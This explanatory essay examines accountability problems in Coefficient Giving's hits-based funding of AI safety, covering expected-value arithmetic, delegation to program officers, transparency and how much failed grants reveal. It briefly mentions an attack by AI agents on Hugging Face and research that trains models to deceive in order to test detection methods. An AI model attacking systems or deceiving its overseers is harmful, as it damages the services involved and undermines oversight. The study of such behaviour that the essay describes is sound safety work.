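# Accountability critiques of hits-based giving in AI safety philanthropy

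## What hits-based giving is and how it reached AI safety

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes (the "hits") to do enough good to outweigh the failures. It matters to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, because the field's largest funder adopted it. That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

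Critics of hits-based giving worry mainly about accountability. If a good funder and a bad one both expect nine grants in ten to fail, outsiders will have trouble telling them apart, and so may the funders themselves.

Holden Karnofsky set out the policy in *Hits-based giving* (2016), while he was running Open Philanthropy. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for strong evidence that a program works, and he warned readers that the new approach would follow very different principles from GiveWell's.

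### The arithmetic of expected value

Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million each. The first will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the second grant, that is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000, or 500 deaths prevented, the same as the first. A funder who cares only about expected value should find the two equally attractive, and Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy did.

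Safe and risky grants still produce very different results when a funder makes many of them. Ten safe grants prevent 5,000 deaths. Ten risky grants also prevent 5,000 on average, but if they succeed or fail independently, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten fail. With fifty grants that chance drops to about half a percent, so the policy suits a funder who can afford many bets. It also depends heavily on the 10% estimate being right. If the real chance of success is 5%, the risky grant is worth half as much as the safe one, yet at either probability the funder will usually see the grant fail.

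In practice nobody has numbers like these. Karnofsky offered the example to illustrate the goal, and he conceded that a funder often cannot quantify expected value. He expected that goal to favor risky projects fairly often, citing past philanthropic successes, philanthropists' freedom from voters and investors, and an analogy with venture capital.

Accounts of hits-based giving differ on how rare hits should be. The essay allows for grants that are more than 90% likely to fail. At a research event in New York, Karnofsky told the audience to imagine ten big bets, nine of which fail "miserably and even comically" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, gave a lower success rate in July 2026, in the discussion that Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?* He said that perhaps 1% of the bets will generate the value of the entire portfolio.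 At that rate, a funder who makes 200 grants a year should expect about two hits.

### Seven rules the funder sets aside

Much of the essay lists seven rules that Open Philanthropy does not follow. Karnofsky thought each was sound for many decisions but wrong for this kind of giving. He applied the same test to all seven, rejecting a rule if it would systematically discourage the best grants imaginable, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution.

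Two of the seven follow almost directly from the arithmetic. Open Philanthropy does not require strong evidence before funding something, because good evidence takes sustained, well-funded work to produce, and ideas that already have it have usually had other backers too. Some work, such as trying to influence policy, is also hard to test in a way that predicts success. Open Philanthropy also does not look for a high probability of success, because justifying one usually takes the same strong evidence that it does not require.

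Under hits-based giving, staff do not defer to experts or conventional wisdom, although they try to know what the experts think. Karnofsky would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person shared his view of a topic, but where experts disagreed, he wanted the freedom to side with some of them. He preferred to avoid controversy, but he thought many hits would come from changing social norms or the minds of powerful people, which somebody always opposes. His example was the contraceptive pill. One philanthropist's money could matter so much partly because the pill's unpopularity kept other funders away.

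The fifth rule was that Karnofsky did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid a good grant because the case for it was too complicated to summarize. So he had staff recommend grants in internal documents, and other people turned those into public write-ups after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

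Karnofsky also declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual "bubbles." He disclosed that he belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning, and that he shared a house with friends from it. Asking friends to recuse themselves would have cut him off from some of the people whose judgment he valued most, and if a handful of projects account for most of the impact, losing even one good idea that way could greatly reduce that impact. Instead of recusal, he proposed that staff disclose their connections to the decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the main issues for themselves, ask how friendship might be distorting their view, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. These safeguards depend on staff policing themselves. Outsiders could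 once see a little of this process, but according to a footnote, in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with.

Last, the funder does not try to avoid looking overconfident and underinformed. Karnofsky granted that a funder who looks this way runs some real risk of being both. He expected a future hit to look like an idea that most people reject, that has little evidence behind it, and that is supported mostly by friends, and he knew that bad ideas look the same way.

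Karnofsky had told outsiders to expect less of the four things they would normally use to check a grant: the evidence, expert opinion, the written reasoning and the independence of the people involved.

### What it does instead

Without those rules, a funder needs another way to tell good bets from bad ones. Open Philanthropy began with three criteria for choosing causes: importance, neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how far effort can help). For a particular project, staff were to consider the best plausible case as a proxy for importance, and the worst to judge how much caution and searching for counterarguments the project needed.

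Most of the other principles are about people. Karnofsky wanted staff to understand a field deeply, or to build a high-trust relationship with someone who did. He wanted as few decision-makers as possible, because a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but rarely brilliant. Every grant formally needed his approval and Tuna's, but the long-term aim was to let the one person who knew most about a cause largely determine its grants, with less scrutiny from above as trust grew. That person would look for strong leaders to support with few or no conditions. Staff would also study the other funders in a field, because if a project suits another funder perfectly but still lacks money, there may be a good reason.

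In Karnofsky's ideal grant, a trusted staff member who knows a cause deeply is very excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange when Karnofsky first hears it, but when he asks about the ways it could fail, the staff member has already thought about them.

He did not want the process to be secret, and he thought published write-ups should show the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process followed, and what readers could do to reach a firm view of their own. But he said these write-ups would not always give a stranger enough reason to take Open Philanthropy at its word, whereas he thought GiveWell's write-ups did give readers enough reason to trust GiveWell.

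All of this invites the charge of arrogance, and Karnofsky closed with a test for distinguishing arrogance from a hits-based mentality. Unlike an arrogant funder, who is certain and jumps to conclusions, a hits-based funder can be excited and openly unsure, and works hard to learn the case against its own ideas. It also keeps to common-sense morality and does not lie to people or coerce them for the sake of the goal. All three differences concern the funder's conduct rather than how its grants turn out, which makes sense when results come late and most grants fail. Karnofsky called the differences observable, and that seems right for honesty about uncertainty. Given the fifth rule, it is much harder for outsiders to see whether staff studied the opposing case.

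### From the essay to AI

In the same year, Karnofsky (2016) described in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* how he had gone from skeptic to advocate on AI risk. When he first encountered the idea in 2007, he was skeptical because hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried, and he guessed that the experts had good reasons. As he got to know AI researchers better, he came to believe that no academic field was really responsible for studying the question, so the experts' silence was weaker evidence against the risk than he had thought.

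Over the same years he also became less insistent on feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. He used to be pessimistic about any project without one. He still thought feedback loops were powerful and that many effective altruists gave them too little weight. But in reading the history of philanthropy, he had found enough people who seemed to have succeeded mainly by thinking hard that he now saw reasonable hope in working without feedback loops, even allowing for the failures that nobody writes about. Supporting AI safety in 2016 required this change of view, because the systems people were worried about did not exist yet.

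In May 2016, a month after the essay on hits, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority and a larger bet that year than any other focus area, measured more in senior staff time than in money. He estimated at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He cited hits-based giving by name as the reason to go ahead without being confident how the future would play out. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger similarly recalled AI safety as a low-probability bet with a really big outcome.

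Karnofsky also published his doubts. He thought that his effective altruist friends and close advisors might be an echo chamber, that publicity about AI risk could lead to harmful regulation, and that work on such a distant technology might be futile. To test his thinking, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to reach skeptics, and had held 25 of these conversations by then. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but this supports his views mildly at best, because most of these researchers had spent little time on the question and a few likely skeptics declined to talk.

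The first grants were small compared with today's, and some went to people with almost no track record. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the example of MATS, now a large training program for AI safety researchers. It was a side project of some Stanford students when it received $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI remains the most disputed grant of the period.

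### The 2025 rewrite

When the organization changed its name in November 2025, it also published new explanations of its main ideas, Jeremy Klemin told readers of its newsletter. One of them, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps much of the 2016 essay, including the example of the 500 and the 5,000 deaths, but its tone is more careful. Coefficient Giving now suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than not, and treats that as a practical reason to lean toward safer grants in some cases. Karnofsky wrote of many failures for each success, whereas Coefficient Giving now predicts that some grants will have no impact, many will perform about as well as expected, and a few will do a disproportionate share of the good.

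Several of the changes would make the policy easier to check. Coefficient Giving still does not insist on strong evidence, but it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs," meaning products that others can see and judge. Staff do not fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like. They look for a strong track record, and grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts over time, which the 2016 essay did not mention. The worst plausible case must now be acceptable, whereas before, staff mainly used it to decide how careful to be.

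The new page also omits conflicts of interest and echo chambers, which were the subject of one of the longest passages in the original, and the question of whether the funder should be able to justify a grant in writing. The page is a short public explainer, so these omissions do not prove that the funder's practice changed. But someone who reads only the current page will not learn that the funder once argued openly for accepting these risks.

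Coefficient Giving's page presents three successes. The organization began funding David Baker's laboratory, which used machine learning to design proteins, in 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. It was the first major funder of the "Yes In My Backyard" movement for more housing, which has since won zoning reforms in California and New York City. It also paid for campaigns that won cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. The disappointments on the page include gene-drive technology against malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, which Congress and others mostly did not fund.

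No AI safety grant appears among the successes or the disappointments, though AI safety is among the organization's largest funding areas. In his March 2026 letter, Berger counts the early funding of AI safety among the organization's biggest wins and cites MATS's figure that over 80% of the program's alumni now work full-time in the field. Outsiders can confirm events such as a prize, a statute or a corporate pledge, but the evidence offered for AI safety is mostly that the field has grown, which is a means to safer AI.

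### Who pays for AI safety

The table gives rough figures for the main funders. Several publish no totals, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and grantmaker, mostly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million (226 grants) | $1 billion or more |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
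| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $35 million (89 grants) | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | none | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million (27 grants) | $20 million |
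| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast-moving fund with several donors | $10 million | no figure |
| Manifund | Open platform for public grants and regranting | $6 million (234 grants) | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that began making grants in 2026 | none | $4 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, often to individuals | $3 million | no figure |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money in 2025. Its share may fall to just over half in 2026, even as its spending more than doubles, because other large donors are arriving.

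In March 2026 Berger warned that the organization's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September, however, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, up from $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). (The $400 million in the table comes from a broader count.) In August alone the organization committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is nearly as much as it committed to this work in all of 2024. Bets of that size are hard to reconcile with the picture of a wide portfolio in which no single failure matters much.

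The donors' wealth also depends on the industry whose risks they want to reduce. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a good deal of their wealth tied to AI, as do the AI company employees who are now becoming donors.

### Why accountability is a question at all

Accountability here means having to give reasons for decisions to someone who can check them and penalize bad ones. Most powerful institutions answer to someone like that, but Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argued in Boston Review in 2013 that foundations hardly do. He quoted the judge Richard Posner, who called the perpetual foundation "answerable to nobody." Voters can remove a politician and customers can leave a company, but a foundation sells nothing and has no investors. American law requires it to pay out at least 5% of its assets each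 year and file a tax form with some basic data, but not to evaluate its grants or publish any evaluations it does. Its grantees know its work best, but they have little reason to criticize the source of their income. Taxpayers also have a stake, because donors receive tax breaks on what they give.

Reich thought foundations' freedom could be a virtue when they used it for long-run experiments that governments and companies avoid, so he did not conclude that foundations should be abolished. In Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a writer who had recently joined a foundation objected that Reich's idea of accountability was too formal. The writer defined accountability as vulnerability to the opinions and potential control of others, however it comes about, and argued that foundations are vulnerable through their reputations and the threat of new laws. The objection is fair, but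 reputation can discipline a funder only if other people can find out what it did and whether it worked.

Coefficient Giving differs a little from the foundation in Reich's account. Good Ventures did not hire its own grantmaking staff. Tuna explained through Stanford PACS (2026), a center for the study of philanthropy, that she wanted a separate body whose research any like-minded donor could use. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz. Those donors can leave if they dislike what they see, which provides some check on the organization, but only wealthy people can apply it.

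Reich and Berger took up the old argument in person at the Asterisk event in July 2026. Reich held that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power and deserves scrutiny before gratitude. Berger sees it as continuous with ordinary personal giving, and thinks that Reich asks for too much public justification. He also pointed out that the people and animals his organization most wants to help often have no vote in the places where governments decide their fate. Someone who would benefit from a malaria vaccine cannot call an American senator. That is a strong reason for philanthropists to step in, but it leaves the same people with no way to correct the philanthropist. (Asterisk disclosed that it receives funding from Coefficient Giving. Reich had sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy split off from it.)

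Berger conceded in the same conversation that much of philanthropy has "painfully weak feedback loops," and he praised GiveWell for using household health surveys to check on the bed nets it had helped to distribute. Surveyors can go back and count bed nets. AI safety grants are meant to benefit nearly everyone, including people not yet born, by preventing a catastrophe. No survey can reach a person who would have died in it, and a world where the grants prevented a disaster may look the same as one where no disaster was coming.

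## The funders' case for judgment over proof

Funders who defend hits-based giving consider evidence, but they expect well-evidenced ideas to have other backers already. They argue that if a funder waits for proof, another million dollars will make less difference. Coefficient Giving calls risky work "structurally neglected" for this reason.

The contraceptive pill shows how much an early donor can matter. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, recount that in the 1950s Gregory Pincus had a research team but could not proceed until Katharine McCormick, a biologist and women's rights activist, wrote a check for $40,000. They tell the story to introduce a long interview with Karnofsky. (Their organization, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, counted Good Ventures as its largest funder.)

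An idea can be neglected because other funders had good reasons to turn it down, which is partly why Karnofsky wanted to rely on people who know the field extremely well. Funders can therefore use neglectedness to decide where to look, but someone still has to use judgment to choose among the neglected ideas.

The historical evidence does not show how good that judgment usually is. Karnofsky drew some of his confidence from a book of a hundred philanthropic successes, which he admitted were cherry-picked. He argued that his best examples did not come from a huge pool, because McCormick and the others would probably have been on a short list of the prominent donors interested in their issues. This argument supports his case a little, but it relies on a guess about how many similar donors failed, and a hits-based funder needs to know roughly how many failures to expect for each hit.

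The argument also gets weaker as a field grows. It applies better to 2015, when very few philanthropists were thinking about AI risk, than to Coefficient Giving's renewed support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The renewal provides $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch in the previous four. Coefficient can examine the years of work it has already funded, so asking for evidence would not push its money toward ideas that others have already explored well.

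Foundations can also take risks that other institutions avoid. Governments have far more money but must justify their spending to voters, and companies need a profit. Karnofsky thought neither had much incentive to prepare for an unlikely global catastrophe. Berger made a similar case about AI, telling Smith that government would not move as fast as philanthropy and that companies should not necessarily regulate themselves. They were discussing Redwood Research, a safety lab that OpenAI brought in to help analyze an attack by AI agents on the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger said this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropic support.

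This is a good reason to let foundations fund speculative or unpopular work, but it doesn't justify keeping their reasoning private, because a foundation that publishes its reasons still has no voters or shareholders who can overrule it.

The case against committees is that averaging reviewers' scores can favor a proposal nobody is excited about over one that some reviewers think is outstanding. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals on a ten-point scale. All five give the first a 6, while two give the second a 10 and three give it a 3. The first wins with an average of 6 to the second's 5.8. Coefficient Giving likewise argues that if committees of seasoned professionals launched all startups, there would be many solid businesses and few breakthroughs.

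Averaging gave the wrong answer if the two enthusiasts were the only reviewers who understood the field, because it discarded the best information available. If they were merely fond of the applicant, averaging protected the funder. Karnofsky preferred a world in which individuals pursue ideas that excite them and the better ideas gain support as they prove their value. That works best with many independent funders. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of AI safety funding in 2025, so an idea that its specialist disliked had few other potential funders.

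### The venture capital analogy

Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital. In both, a funder divides a fixed sum among projects whose results could vary enormously, and a few big winners produce most of the return. He thought the approach might suit philanthropy even better than investing, because philanthropists do not need their money back and can wait longer for results.

Investors in venture-backed technology companies also wait years for results. The writer Nadia Asparouhova says they wait four to seven years on average for an "exit," when they can cash out. She says funders in the social sector would find it ludicrous to wait that long to learn whether a grant had worked. Her comparison is a useful correction for anyone who expects results from a research grant after 18 months.

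But investors learn a lot while they wait. A startup that needs more money usually sells shares, and its earlier backers learn from the price what other people, risking their own money, think it is worth. They can also see whether customers buy the product. Eventually the company finds a buyer, lists its shares or closes, and the venture firm records a gain or a loss. The people whose money the firm manages see the result and can refuse to invest in its next fund.

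A charity has no share price, and its funders are often not the people it is meant to help. If a funder doubles a grant and the grantee doubles its staff, that growth isn't evidence that the work is good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venture Capital and Philanthropy*, an opinion piece that calls the two a bad fit, adds that nonprofits rarely have clear goals and that their executives face little pressure to change as long as they raise enough money.

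Some AI safety grantees do face a partial substitute for a market. The training program MATS now admits about 4% to 7% of its applicants, and its alumni are a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes, according to Coefficient Giving. Those employers make their own hiring decisions, so their choices are decent evidence that they find the training useful, but not evidence of how much safer AI has become as a result.

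Losses also work differently in philanthropy than in investing. Shareholders in a limited liability company can generally lose only what they put in, even if the company causes a lot of harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* pointed this out and objected to comparing hits-based giving to prospecting for gold, because a prospector can at worst find no gold, while a grant can accidentally make a catastrophe more likely.

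The possibility of harm lowers a grant's expected value. If the $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths also has a 5% chance of causing 5,000, its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to 250. If the chance of harm is also 10%, the expected value is zero, but a funder who looks only for hits will still find just as many.

Karnofsky told Wiblin that supporters of nanotechnology had set back their own field by creating hype without building strong ties to scientists, which made some topics almost impossible to work on in academia. He believed the same thing had happened in cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them), and he wanted to avoid repeating it with AI safety.

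The Center for Effective Philanthropy reports that Mario Morino, a technology entrepreneur who co-founded Venture Philanthropy Partners in 2000, once thought venture capital a great analogy for philanthropy but has since qualified that view. The analogy supports making many bets and accepting that most will lose. It offers much less support for trusting the person who picks them, because venture investors can base that trust on measurable returns.

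### Funding people rather than projects

If evidence is not enough to decide which grants to make, someone has to use judgment, and a donor with billions to give cannot study every proposal. *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017) uses an imaginary grant for research into new malaria treatments to describe three ways to delegate these decisions.

In a project-based approach, a program officer (the staff member responsible for a cause) finds the research and presents it to the donor, who decides whether it is likely to succeed. In a people-based approach, the donor chooses an officer they trust and defers heavily to them, perhaps without knowing the details of the research. In a process-based approach, the donor sets criteria, asks a panel of experts to score each proposal, and combines the scores by a fixed rule. Government funders such as the US National Institutes of Health often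 work this way.

Karnofsky objected to project-based giving because it leaves the decision to the least informed person. The grantee usually knows the most about a plan, the officer knows less, and the donor knows the least. Officers then recommend grants they can easily justify instead of the ones they think are best. He thought formal processes were excellent for funders who mainly want to avoid unfairness or poor work, but too slow and rigid for funders seeking hits. He also worried that applicants would tailor their applications to the criteria.

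He therefore thought that trusting people was ideal for hits-based giving. He aimed to find officers who would make the decisions that he and Tuna would make if the two of them had more expertise, context and time. He encouraged the officers to look for grantees in the same way. Even when a grant was mainly a bet on the people, staff asked for an outline of the planned projects, but they tended not to attach conditions because the plans might change.

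Karnofsky acknowledged that deference has weaknesses. It depends entirely on picking the right people, and he knew of no reliable and reasonably quick way to do that. It also leaves room for arbitrary decisions, including ones based on relationships instead of merit. A funder who simply backs impressive people will probably end up in fields that are already popular, when the aim was to find neglected ones.

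His compromise was a "50/40/10" rule. He and Tuna wanted to understand and be excited about at least half of an officer's grants, measured in dollars. For another 40%, they only needed to be able to imagine being convinced if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% at their own discretion, even if he and Tuna could not see the case for it at all. These grants required only a short email from the officer and went through if nobody objected within 24 hours.

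The rule makes officers answer to somebody, which critics sometimes don't acknowledge. But it tests agreement, so an officer could satisfy it for years with grants that Karnofsky and Tuna found persuasive but that achieved nothing.

A bet on a person can succeed. In 2015, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) hired Lewis Bollard to lead its work on farm animals, a couple of years after he left law school, and said publicly that it worried he might be too inexperienced. It now credits his team's grants with improving the lives of billions of animals, largely through corporate commitments that outsiders can check.

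Since then, the organization has given more say to the staff who know each grant best. Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that a typical AI safety or biosecurity grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Berger wants to keep giving staff more autonomy and has warned that growth and new donors will tempt the organization to become too cautious.

### What public discussion is for

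Some of what a specialist knows is difficult to publish. Karnofsky told Wiblin that the most valuable information concerns who is good at their job, what a field needs most and how to deal with political opponents. People share such things only with someone they trust, and they would soon stop confiding in a grantmaker who published them. Other reasoning is hard to summarize, so Karnofsky did not want staff to choose grants based on how easily they could explain them publicly. His example was Open Philanthropy's work on how governments stabilize the economy. He thought the difficulty of explaining this work was related to why other funders had neglected it.

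In 2007, he had held nearly the opposite view, calling large foundations' habit of keeping their data and reasoning confidential "mind-blowing arrogance." But in *Some thoughts on public discourse* (2017), he wrote that he could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed the organization's views. He added that nearly all the useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people, who usually had some relationship with the staff, and that careless public writing could damage the organization's reputation and its relationships with those people.

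Karnofsky considered a less flattering explanation, that he had valued openness when he was an outsider who needed information and valued it less once he could get that information privately. He accepted that this was part of the reason but thought the other reasons mattered more.

His experience deserves some weight, since few funders had tried so hard to explain themselves in public. But a year later, he told Wiblin that practically everyone who advises a program officer either wants money now or may want it in the future. He repeated a joke that once you become a philanthropist, you never again tell a bad joke, because everybody laughs. If the best critics are insiders and many insiders want grants, the funder may be missing the criticism it most needs. Outsiders know less, but more of them can criticize the funder bluntly without risking a grant.

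In *What is the role of public discussion* (2021), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum found Karnofsky's reasons for not requiring strong evidence or full written justification reasonable, and accepted that some philanthropy should run without full transparency. But the contributor asked what outsiders should then debate if they did not know how much evidence or expected impact a grant needed.

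The contributor compared Open Philanthropy's case for funding Ought, an AI research organization, with a dispute over charter cities. The Charter Cities Institute had claimed that building new cities with their own rules could do as much good as GiveWell's top charities. Rethink Priorities, a research group, published a longer analysis that disagreed, and the institute's head replied that more optimistic assumptions were reasonable. Readers could follow that dispute because both sides had given numbers. The contributor took the case for Ought to be roughly that AI safety is very important, a trusted advisor was excited and the operation looked sound. An outsider can add little to that argument beyond saying that they are excited too.

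The post suggested that public discussion might settle narrow factual questions, help people who already have private context, or train future staff. Someone replied that outsiders can also make useful points without access to private conversations. They can point out that a cause has made little progress in three to five years, that an organization keeps changing its chief executive, or that a relevant expert disagrees.

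Publishing also helps people other than the funder. Readers of Karnofsky's 2017 post said that Open Philanthropy's reports on global risks had saved them months of repeating the research. One reader noted that as an organization becomes more expert, it gains less from public discussion while everyone else gains more. Karnofsky worried about how the next generation of informed critics would develop if all serious conversations took place in private.

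### Is rigor impossible for unprecedented risks?

Supporters of AI safety grants can also argue that critics who ask for rigor are asking for the impossible, because nothing like advanced AI has existed before. This argument combines three claims: there is no base rate, nobody can observe the outcome in time, and there is no agreed measure of progress.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from the base rate, which is how often fires have happened in similar houses. There is no such record for AI takeovers, so it would be unreasonable to demand a statistical estimate of the chance of one, or of how much a grant reduces that chance. People can still record their judgments, as Karnofsky did with his 2016 forecast of transformative AI, and shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In March 2026, Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had been much more accurate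 than he had, a comparison he could make because their expectations were specific enough to check against what happened.

A funder with no past cases to count has to rely more on argument, so it becomes more important to examine the argument. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, supported the growth of AI safety and thought it was one of the best things to work on. But he believed the classic arguments about AI risk had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers they had motivated, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

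The claim about timing is hard to dispute for the final outcome, since an averted catastrophe may look the same as one that was never coming. Berger wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025 that the enormous potential upside of such grants can more than make up for "the lack of learning and adjustment over time." That holds only if the estimate of the upside is about right, and a funder who cannot learn from results has fewer chances to discover an error. But a grantmaker can say, long before the final outcome, what a project should produce within a year and what would be a reason to stop.

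The claim that nobody can measure progress was stronger in 2016 than it is now. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky described a field with many well-defined projects, in which researchers can tell whether they have solved the problem. For example, they can train a model to deceive and then test whether a method detects the deception. Other researchers can check such a result, though it does not prove that future systems will be safe. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and has a large financial stake in the company.

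Other work remains much harder to judge. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving until 2025, separates alignment research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate from what he calls conceptual research. Funders can fairly cite the lack of an agreed measure to defend a grant for conceptual work, but not to defend every AI safety grant. That defense is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's rule against funding a project when staff are unsure what success would look like.

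All three claims are reasons not to demand proof of results before or soon after a grant, but a funder who accepts them can still write down in advance why it is making the grant and what it expects to happen. Such records don't have to discourage risky bets, because the funder can predict that a project will probably fail. Suppose a grantmaker estimates that each of 50 unrelated projects has a 10% chance of reaching a stated goal. If the estimates are right, about five should reach it. If none does, the estimates were probably too high, since accurate estimates would produce that result only about once in 200 times.

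Open Philanthropy was already asking for such predictions by 2018. Karnofsky told Wiblin that a program officer proposing a grant had to write down predictions with probabilities, the best case against the grant, and how and when Open Philanthropy would be able to judge its progress.

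## The objection that tolerated failure removes feedback

Written predictions help a funder learn only if some result would count as evidence that the funder was wrong, and critics of hits-based giving doubt that any result would. A funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail can describe every failure as one of the nine. The hit that should make up for them may be decades away, and until it comes the funder has little reason to change course.

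The strength of this objection depends on whether a critic wants to show that one grant was a bad bet, that a whole portfolio was not worth its cost, or that betting on hits is a worse strategy than backing proven programs. Failure is weak evidence about a single grant but much better evidence about a portfolio, provided the funder can recognize a hit.

### One failed grant

Suppose a funder believes that 10% of its grants are hits, and a critic thinks 2% are. The funder therefore gives the next grant a 90% chance of failing, and the critic gives it 98%. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should, after one failure, favor the critic's by only 52% to 48%.

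Open Philanthropy reached much the same conclusion about its own grants. It had originally expected to review each one in depth and publish the results. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that it had dropped that plan because closely tracking each grant "isn't very informative" under hits-based giving. Staff would instead phone grantees about every six months. Davis reasoned that if a grant with a 50% chance of success failed, that would not necessarily be a reason to rethink how to give, and expected most grants to yield no lessons.

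The arithmetic is on Davis's side, but it counts only whether a grant failed, and the reasons for a failure can be far more informative. One of Davis's own examples is a grant to Protect the People, which hoped to get 150 Haitian farmers into seasonal work in the United States in 2016 and managed 58. Staff learned that American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than they had assumed, and that the visa process was too bureaucratic for a lasting program. They had been wrong about something specific, and one grant was enough to find it out. (Even this lesson is shaky. After the grant ended, two of the farms secured another 59 visas, and Davis wondered whether the funder had given up too early.)

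A funder can learn from a single failed grant that its reasons for making the grant were false, if someone wrote those reasons down and later asked why the grant failed. Funders who expect failure may not investigate its causes.

### Twenty failed grants

Suppose the funder makes twenty unrelated grants and none is a hit. If the funder's estimate of a 10% hit rate is right, the chance of this is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or 12%. If the critic's estimate of 2% is right, the chance is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or 67%. The person who started at even odds should then put about 85% on the critic's view. After fifty failures in a row, the odds would be about 70 to 1 in the critic's favor.

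A funder therefore cannot adequately answer a long run of failures by saying it expected most grants to fail. The stakes are also large because each grant is worth five times as much at the funder's rate as at the critic's.

The rarer the hits a funder promises, the longer it can go without one. At Berger's hit rate of 1%, 200 grants have a 13% chance of producing no hits, and Coefficient Giving made only slightly more than 200 AI safety grants in 2025. Rare hits make feedback much slower but do not eliminate it.

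All of this assumes that everyone can tell hits from misses. Suppose instead that reviewers looking back over the grants count 80% of the hits as successes, but also 20% of the misses. At the 10% hit rate, they would count 8 of the 10 hits and 18 of the 90 misses in a hundred grants, for a total of 26 apparent successes. At the 2% rate, the total would be about 21.

Reviewers' mistakes shrink a fivefold difference between the two funders' success rates to apparent rates of 26% and 21%, so telling the funders apart takes roughly 300 grants. With that many, reviewers should count about 78 apparent successes for one funder and 64 for the other, while luck typically shifts either count by about seven. Someone who used the midpoint as the cutoff would pick the right rate about five times in six. If reviewers never made mistakes, about 30 grants would give the same accuracy.

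The apparent successes are also a poor guide to what the funder should do next, because studying them to learn what works mostly means studying misses. At the 10% rate, only eight of the 26 are real hits, and at the 2% rate, about one in thirteen apparent successes is real.

This example is generous because it assumes the reviewers' error rates are known. If they approve 25% of the misses instead of 20%, a funder with a 2% hit rate will also see 26% of its grants judged successful, the same as the good funder. No number of grants will then distinguish the two funders. Coefficient Giving could accumulate 300 AI safety grants in under two years, but it lacks a dependable way to tell which of them made a catastrophe less likely, and this is a more serious problem for AI safety than the rarity of hits.

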